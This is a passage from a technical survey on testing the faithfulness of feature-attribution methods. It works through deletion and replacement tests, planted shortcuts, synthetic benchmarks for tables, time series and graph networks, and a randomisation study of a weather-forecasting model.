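| Probabilities for a chosen answer | Deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and comparing the explanations of two answers |
| Only the written text | The same checks, with probabilities estimated from repeated answers |
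| Fine-tuning through the provider | Planted shortcuts, on a copy of the model |

Estimating probabilities from text alone takes many answers. If a model answers "yes" about half the time, 100 answers to the original prompt and 100 to the shortened one give a difference with a standard error of about 0.07, so a drop of less than about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a drop of 0.05 takes about 800 answers to each version. Testing 50 words one at a time at that precision would take about 41,000 answers, so deleting whole sentences is often more practical.

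If the provider allows fine-tuning, a tester without access to the weights can plant a shortcut and so know which token an attribution method should identify. Following Bastings and colleagues' procedure, the tester fine-tunes the model so that a made-up token determines its reply, then confirms that the fine-tuned copy relies on that token. Through an API, the tester can check only methods that work from inputs and outputs, such as LIME.

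Deletion tests on prompts also need to correct for lost information, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* does. If one method selects long, informative words and another selects commas, deleting ten tokens chosen by the first removes far more information than deleting ten chosen by the second.

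## Tables, time series and graphs

A tester can grey out a pixel or mask a word, but the columns of a table often have no natural blank value. Columns also tend to depend on one another, so changing one alone can produce an unrealistic row.

### Replacing a column that depends on another

Suppose a lender's table has two columns, income and rent, and each is either high (1) or low (−1). Of the applicants, 45% are high on both, 45% are low on both, and 5% are in each of the two mixed groups. The model's score is the income value, so it ignores rent. An applicant with high income and high rent gets a score of 1, and the average score is 0.

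To remove this applicant's income, the tester draws replacement values and averages the model's output. Marginal replacement draws from all the incomes in the table. Half of these are low, so the average output is 0, a drop of 1. Conditional replacement draws only from applicants with the same rent. 90% of applicants with high rent have a high income, so the average output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a drop of 0.2.

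Shapley values also need the expected output when only the rent is known, and the two kinds of replacement disagree about that too.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output when neither column is known | 0 | 0 |
| Output when only income is known | 1 | 1 |
| Output when only rent is known | 0 | 0.8 |
| Output when both are known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of income | 1 | ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6 |
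| Score of rent | 0 | ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4 |

Marginal replacement gives the unused column a score of zero, as the dummy property requires. However, half of the altered rows combine a high rent with a low income, while only 10% of high-rent applicants have a low income. Conditional replacement keeps the rows realistic but gives the unused column a nonzero score.

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement can also reverse the result of a fidelity test. If the tester removes one column at a time, the scores (1, 0) have an infidelity of 0 with marginal replacement and 0.32 with conditional replacement. The scores (0.6, 0.4) have an infidelity of 0.16 with both, so each attribution has the lower infidelity under the kind of replacement used to compute it. A study that reports a deletion test on a table therefore needs to state which kind it used.

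Conditional replacement is also much harder to carry out. In a table with 20 columns, few if any applicants have the same values in the other 19, so the tester needs a second model to estimate what the missing value could have been.

### Checks for tree ensembles

Many models for tables are tree ensembles, such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. A tree might output 10 if income is above 3 and 2 otherwise. Its gradient is zero for every applicant who isn't exactly at the threshold, even though crossing the threshold changes the output by 8, so gradient methods are useless here. Trees also have no layers, which rules out the check that randomises layers from the top down, but most of the other checks still work.

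| Check | How to run it on a tree ensemble |
|---|---|
| Randomise the model | Shuffle the output values among the leaves, or the columns among the splits |
| Shuffle the labels | Retrain the ensemble, which is usually quick |
| Dummy property | List the columns that no split uses and see whether they score zero |
| Deletion, stability and repeated runs | Query the model as usual |
| Comparison with an exact answer | Compute exact Shapley values with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees |

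Shuffling only a tree's leaf values keeps its splits, so an attribution method may correctly keep crediting the same columns. Shuffling which column each split uses is a stronger test.

Comparing KernelSHAP with TreeSHAP can show how much of KernelSHAP's error comes from sampling, but only if both treat missing columns the same way. One version of TreeSHAP replaces missing values with values from a set of background rows (marginal replacement). Another uses the number of training rows that reached each branch, which roughly approximates conditional replacement. Two correct programs could therefore return different scores for a forest that splits on two correlated columns, such as income and rent.

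### Tables with known effects

Synthetic tables drawn from known distributions remove the need to estimate conditional values. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) released a set of such tables, XAI-Bench, with *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. For instance, if two columns follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the expected value of one given the other is 0.8 times the other. A program can therefore calculate the conditional Shapley values and compare a method's scores with them. *IG2* (2024) uses the benchmark to test a variant of integrated gradients, and lists this comparison with four other measures: faithfulness, infidelity, ROAR and a test of whether the features' effects decrease in the order of their scores.

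Shapley values are a suitable known answer only for someone who wants Shapley values. OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmark that covers synthetic and real tables, uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as the known answer in some tests. For the loan applicant in the first section, the coefficients rank debt above income. Such a test would give a lower score to coefficient × value, which ranks income first, even though both rankings are correct readings of the formula. Dembinsky and colleagues count 11 metrics in OpenXAI, all for fidelity or stability.

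Two equally accurate models may rely on different columns of the same data, so *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted model, as AttributionLab does for images. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that many generated tables make the same columns important for every row. Such tables can't test whether a method detects, for example, that debt matters only for applicants with low incomes.

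Known effects also help to explain why attribution methods disagree. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes as a sum of separate effects plus noise,

$$Y=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{12}\beta_j\,g(X_j)+\varepsilon,$$

where g could be linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and some versions used categories instead of numbers. They trained 200 networks for each setting. For each column, they then correlated the method's scores across 1,000 test rows with the true effects βⱼg(Xⱼ).

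| Methods | Agreement with the true effects |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Around zero for numbers, sometimes negative for categories |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP rule | Good for linear effects, much worse for non-linear ones |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with the average row as baseline | High |
| DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which average over many baselines | High, and best for weak and medium effects |

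The gradient's failure is expected. If the effect of income is 2 × income, the effect varies from row to row but the gradient is always 2, so the two can't correlate. When Koenen and Wright instead tested whether methods could identify which 10 of 20 columns mattered at all, the gradient was almost perfect for linear and categorical effects. Integrated gradients did worse on this test, even with the average row as baseline. One reason is that an important column gets a score near zero in any row where its value is close to the baseline.

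Data preparation also matters. Methods with a baseline of zero became less accurate when columns were unscaled or categories were coded as 1, 2, 3 and so on, because zero was no longer a typical value. Shifting each column to have an average of zero largely removed the problem, as did using the average row as the baseline.

Koenen and Wright conclude that attribution methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines. This result is partly built into their measure, correlation, which does not change when a different baseline adds a constant to every score. The columns in their data are independent and do not interact, so the study does not cover the disagreement in the income and rent example.

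### Time steps and channels

A time series with several channels is a table whose columns are repeated at every time step. A hospital monitor might record heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen once a minute. If a model raises an alarm because blood pressure fell at minute 40, a correct attribution has to identify both the minute and the channel. People find it harder to judge an attribution map of a time series by eye than one laid over a photograph.

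Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 synthetic datasets to test this. Each example has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. The background is random noise or one of six other kinds of series. Within a chosen region, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The region might be a box in the middle, a box that moves between examples, a few time steps or a few channels. (Some of the datasets differed in the position of the signal instead, or used MNIST digits with one axis treated as time.)

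They trained two kinds of LSTM, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. They reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy, and compared ten attribution methods with a random ranking. They deleted values by replacing them with draws from the distribution that generated the data. This avoids the obvious blanks that other deletion tests leave, but in a series where each value depends on the last, a replacement can still break that dependence.

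The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted nearly every channel within them. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of method. On the ordinary LSTM, deleting the top-ranked values lowered accuracy no faster than deleting random ones. The methods with the steepest falls in accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall, so the deletion curves were a poor guide to correctness.

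Recall can be low even when the attribution method is correct. The larger boxes cover more than 35% of the values, or at least 875 of them, and all carry the same signal. With independent noise of standard deviation 1, the average of four such values gives the right class 97.7% of the time. A network could therefore be accurate while using only a small part of the box, and a correct map would highlight only that part. Low precision is stronger evidence of a faulty method, because the highlighted channels outside the box contain no signal.

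Ismail and colleagues suspected that the methods were mixing up the two dimensions. When they gave the whole series to an image network, or rearranged it into a single long channel, the maps became much clearer. Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores the dimensions separately:

1. Blank out all channels at one time step, recompute the map and add up how much it changed. Repeat for every time step.
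2. For the time steps that changed the map most, blank out one channel at a time and measure the change in the same way.
3. Multiply the time step's score by the channel's score.

The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve on the TCN, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Box in the middle | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
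| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling improves the gradient's scores by a fifth in one case and by half in the other, but they remain low. Rescaling is also slow. If five of the 50 time steps pass the threshold, the method needs 50 + 5 × 50 = 300 extra maps for a single example.

The multiplication may cause its own errors. Ismail and colleagues describe the second step as blanking a channel at one time step, but the formula in their algorithm blanks it at every time step, which gives each channel a single score for the whole series. If a model uses heart rate at minute 10 and blood pressure at minute 40, both minutes and both channels score highly, so the product also wrongly highlights heart rate at minute 40 and blood pressure at minute 10. Rescaling also measures changes in the map, not in the model's output, so it cannot correct a method whose maps don't depend on the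 model.

### Nodes, edges and messages

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds or bank accounts joined by payments. Each node usually has features, such as an account's age. An attribution can therefore score nodes, edges or node features, and a method that does well on one may do badly on another.

A graph neural network (GNN) updates each node using messages from its neighbours. In each layer, node u receives

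$$h_u^{\text{new}}=\text{UPD}\Bigl(\text{AGG}_{v\in N(u)}\,\text{MSG}(h_u,h_v),\ h_u\Bigr),$$

where h is a node's current list of numbers, N(u) the set of its neighbours, MSG computes a message, AGG combines the messages and UPD merges the result with the node's own numbers. After three layers, a node can receive information from nodes three edges away.

Removing an edge from a graph and setting its message to zero can have opposite effects. Suppose AGG takes the average and a node's three neighbours send 6, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. If the tester removes the edge to the last neighbour, the average rises to 4, because the weight of each remaining message increases from a third to a half. If that neighbour's message is set to zero instead, the average falls to 2.67. Removing an edge also blocks any information from more distant nodes that would have passed through it.

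### What a planted motif proves

Many tests of graph explanations plant a small pattern, or motif, in a random graph and treat it as the correct explanation. Faber and colleagues criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). The graph may contain several patterns that each predict the label, and the network may have learned a different one from the planted motif. A weak network may have learned something else. Trivial methods can also recover some planted motifs.

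A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangle on top. If nothing else in the graph contains a triangle, a network could recognise the house from its triangle alone. A correct map would highlight only the triangle, which has three of the house's five nodes and three of its six edges. Its overlap with the whole house (the Jaccard index) would be 0.6 for nodes and 0.5 for edges, while a map that wrongly highlighted the whole house would score 1.

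*GraphFramEx* gives evidence that some planted answers are too easy to find. Personalised PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk from the target reaches them, did best on the paper's synthetic benchmarks. PageRank uses only the graph and would give the same ranking for an untrained network. Gradient-based methods did better on graphs with a more complex structure.

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduces a generator called ShapeGGen, designed to avoid these problems. A node's label depends on how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood, and the generator provides separate correct explanations for nodes, edges and node features. Of eight methods, SubgraphX, which searches for influential parts of the graph, was the most accurate on average. For node features, the best method's fidelity score was only 0.001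 better than a random explanation's.

The generator determines how the labels arise, but not what a trained network uses to predict them. For example, the network could count houses by detecting only their roofs. In the standard version, four of each node's 11 features are also correlated with its label, so the network may rely partly on those instead of the motifs. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (May 2026), a study of planted biological patterns, has a similar gap. Its networks reached perfect test accuracy, and it concludes that differences between four attribution methods must come from the methods. Perfect accuracy rules out a weak network, but the network could have learned any of several patterns that are sufficient to predict the labels.

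*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) uses 50,000 real molecules and seven simple rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron. A network that detects boron almost without error almost certainly uses the boron atom. The harder rules are less convincing as known answers, since the best network's F1 score for rings of more than six atoms, averaged over the two classes, was only 70%.

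The benchmark also tests molecules in which the pattern is absent, which make up 98% of the boron task. No atom should stand out in these molecules, so a method fails if any atom's score lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the scores. For example, if the middle half runs from 0.4 to 0.6, any score below 0.1 or above 0.9 counts as a failure. A map that gives every atom the same score always passes, so the benchmark separately checks whether a method ranks the right atoms first when the pattern is present. A correct map could also fail the test, because the network might treat some atoms as stronger evidence against boron than others.

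### Testing without a planted answer

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, test attributions without having to decide what the network should have learned. They delete edges, or replace node features with values from a node with a different prediction, first in the order given by the attribution and then in random orders. Their "pertinence" is the share of steps at which the attribution's order lowers the output further than a random order does. They ran eight methods on ten tasks, generating about two million explanations. The table gives the results for classifying nodes.

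| Method | Node features | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer, which learns a mask for each input | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GraphMask, which learns which messages can be dropped | 0.52 | 0.43 |

GNNExplainer ranks features well but edges hardly better than chance, while guided backpropagation does the reverse. A single combined score would hide this difference. Ties count as losses and are common when there are few features to delete, so a method can score below 0.5 without being worse than random.

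Deletion tests can miss serious failures on graphs too. Some GNNs produce an explanation as part of their own calculation, so users might expect it to be faithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that many of these networks can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label, and that most fidelity metrics can fail to detect this.

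### A weather model and five random copies

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, carried out one of the more careful randomisation tests on a graph network. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models. They tested a model similar to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather forecaster, which predicts the next state of the atmosphere from two earlier states six hours apart. The input has about 4.8 million numbers in 166 fields, where a field is one variable at one time over the whole globe. Each explanation concerns a single predicted number, such as rainfall at one grid point.

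They replaced all the model's weights with random ones five times, using a different seed each time, and computed integrated gradients for the trained model and each random copy. They then made four comparisons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Trained model's map with a random model's map | Whether training changes the map |
| Random models' maps with one another | How alike maps are when nothing has been learned |
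| Trained model's map with the raw input | Whether the map copies the input |
| Random models' maps with the raw input | How much copying happens without training |

They compared the maps using Pearson correlation. Most scores are almost zero because the forecast at one point depends mainly on nearby weather, and these would have inflated a rank correlation, as black pixels do on MNIST. They also ranked the 166 fields by their share of the total attribution and compared the rankings.

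In the main example, a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in August 2020, the random models' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's map. The same was true of the field rankings. The result held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 with especially large errors. Gradient times input gave similar results.

The comparison between random models makes this test better than a single similarity score, because it shows how much graph structure, the input and the model's skip connections can make any two maps alike. It also catches methods that return pure noise. Their correlation would be near zero in both of the first two comparisons, so training would make no visible difference. In the original test, noise would have looked like perfect sensitivity to the weights. A method that ignores only the last layers could still pass, as with any test that randomises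 everything at once.

The comparison with the raw input is less conclusive. The maps had almost no correlation with it, but a map can copy the size of every input value and still have no correlation if the signs vary at random. The field rankings, which ignore signs, did resemble a ranking by input size. Lucatelli and colleagues therefore ran deletion tests with input size as a control. They set each field to its average in turn and recorded how much the forecast changed. The attribution shares predicted these changes better than input size, so the method did more than pick out large values.

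The tests that deleted single values or whole fields in order of importance always left one value in place, the previous value of the predicted variable at the target point. A skip connection copies that value straight to the output, so deleting it would have made almost any ranking that put it first look faithful.

The explanations suggest why the model forecast the hurricane's rainfall badly. For temperature, which it predicted well, the most important input by far was the temperature near the same place six hours earlier. For rainfall, importance was spread over many fields, led by temperature and air-pressure patterns at higher altitudes, with little for moisture or wind. Lucatelli and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. One reason for caution is that weather fields are correlated. Setting moisture to its average while leaving temperature and pressure unchanged may create an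 atmosphere that could not exist, and the other fields may already carry some of the information about moisture.
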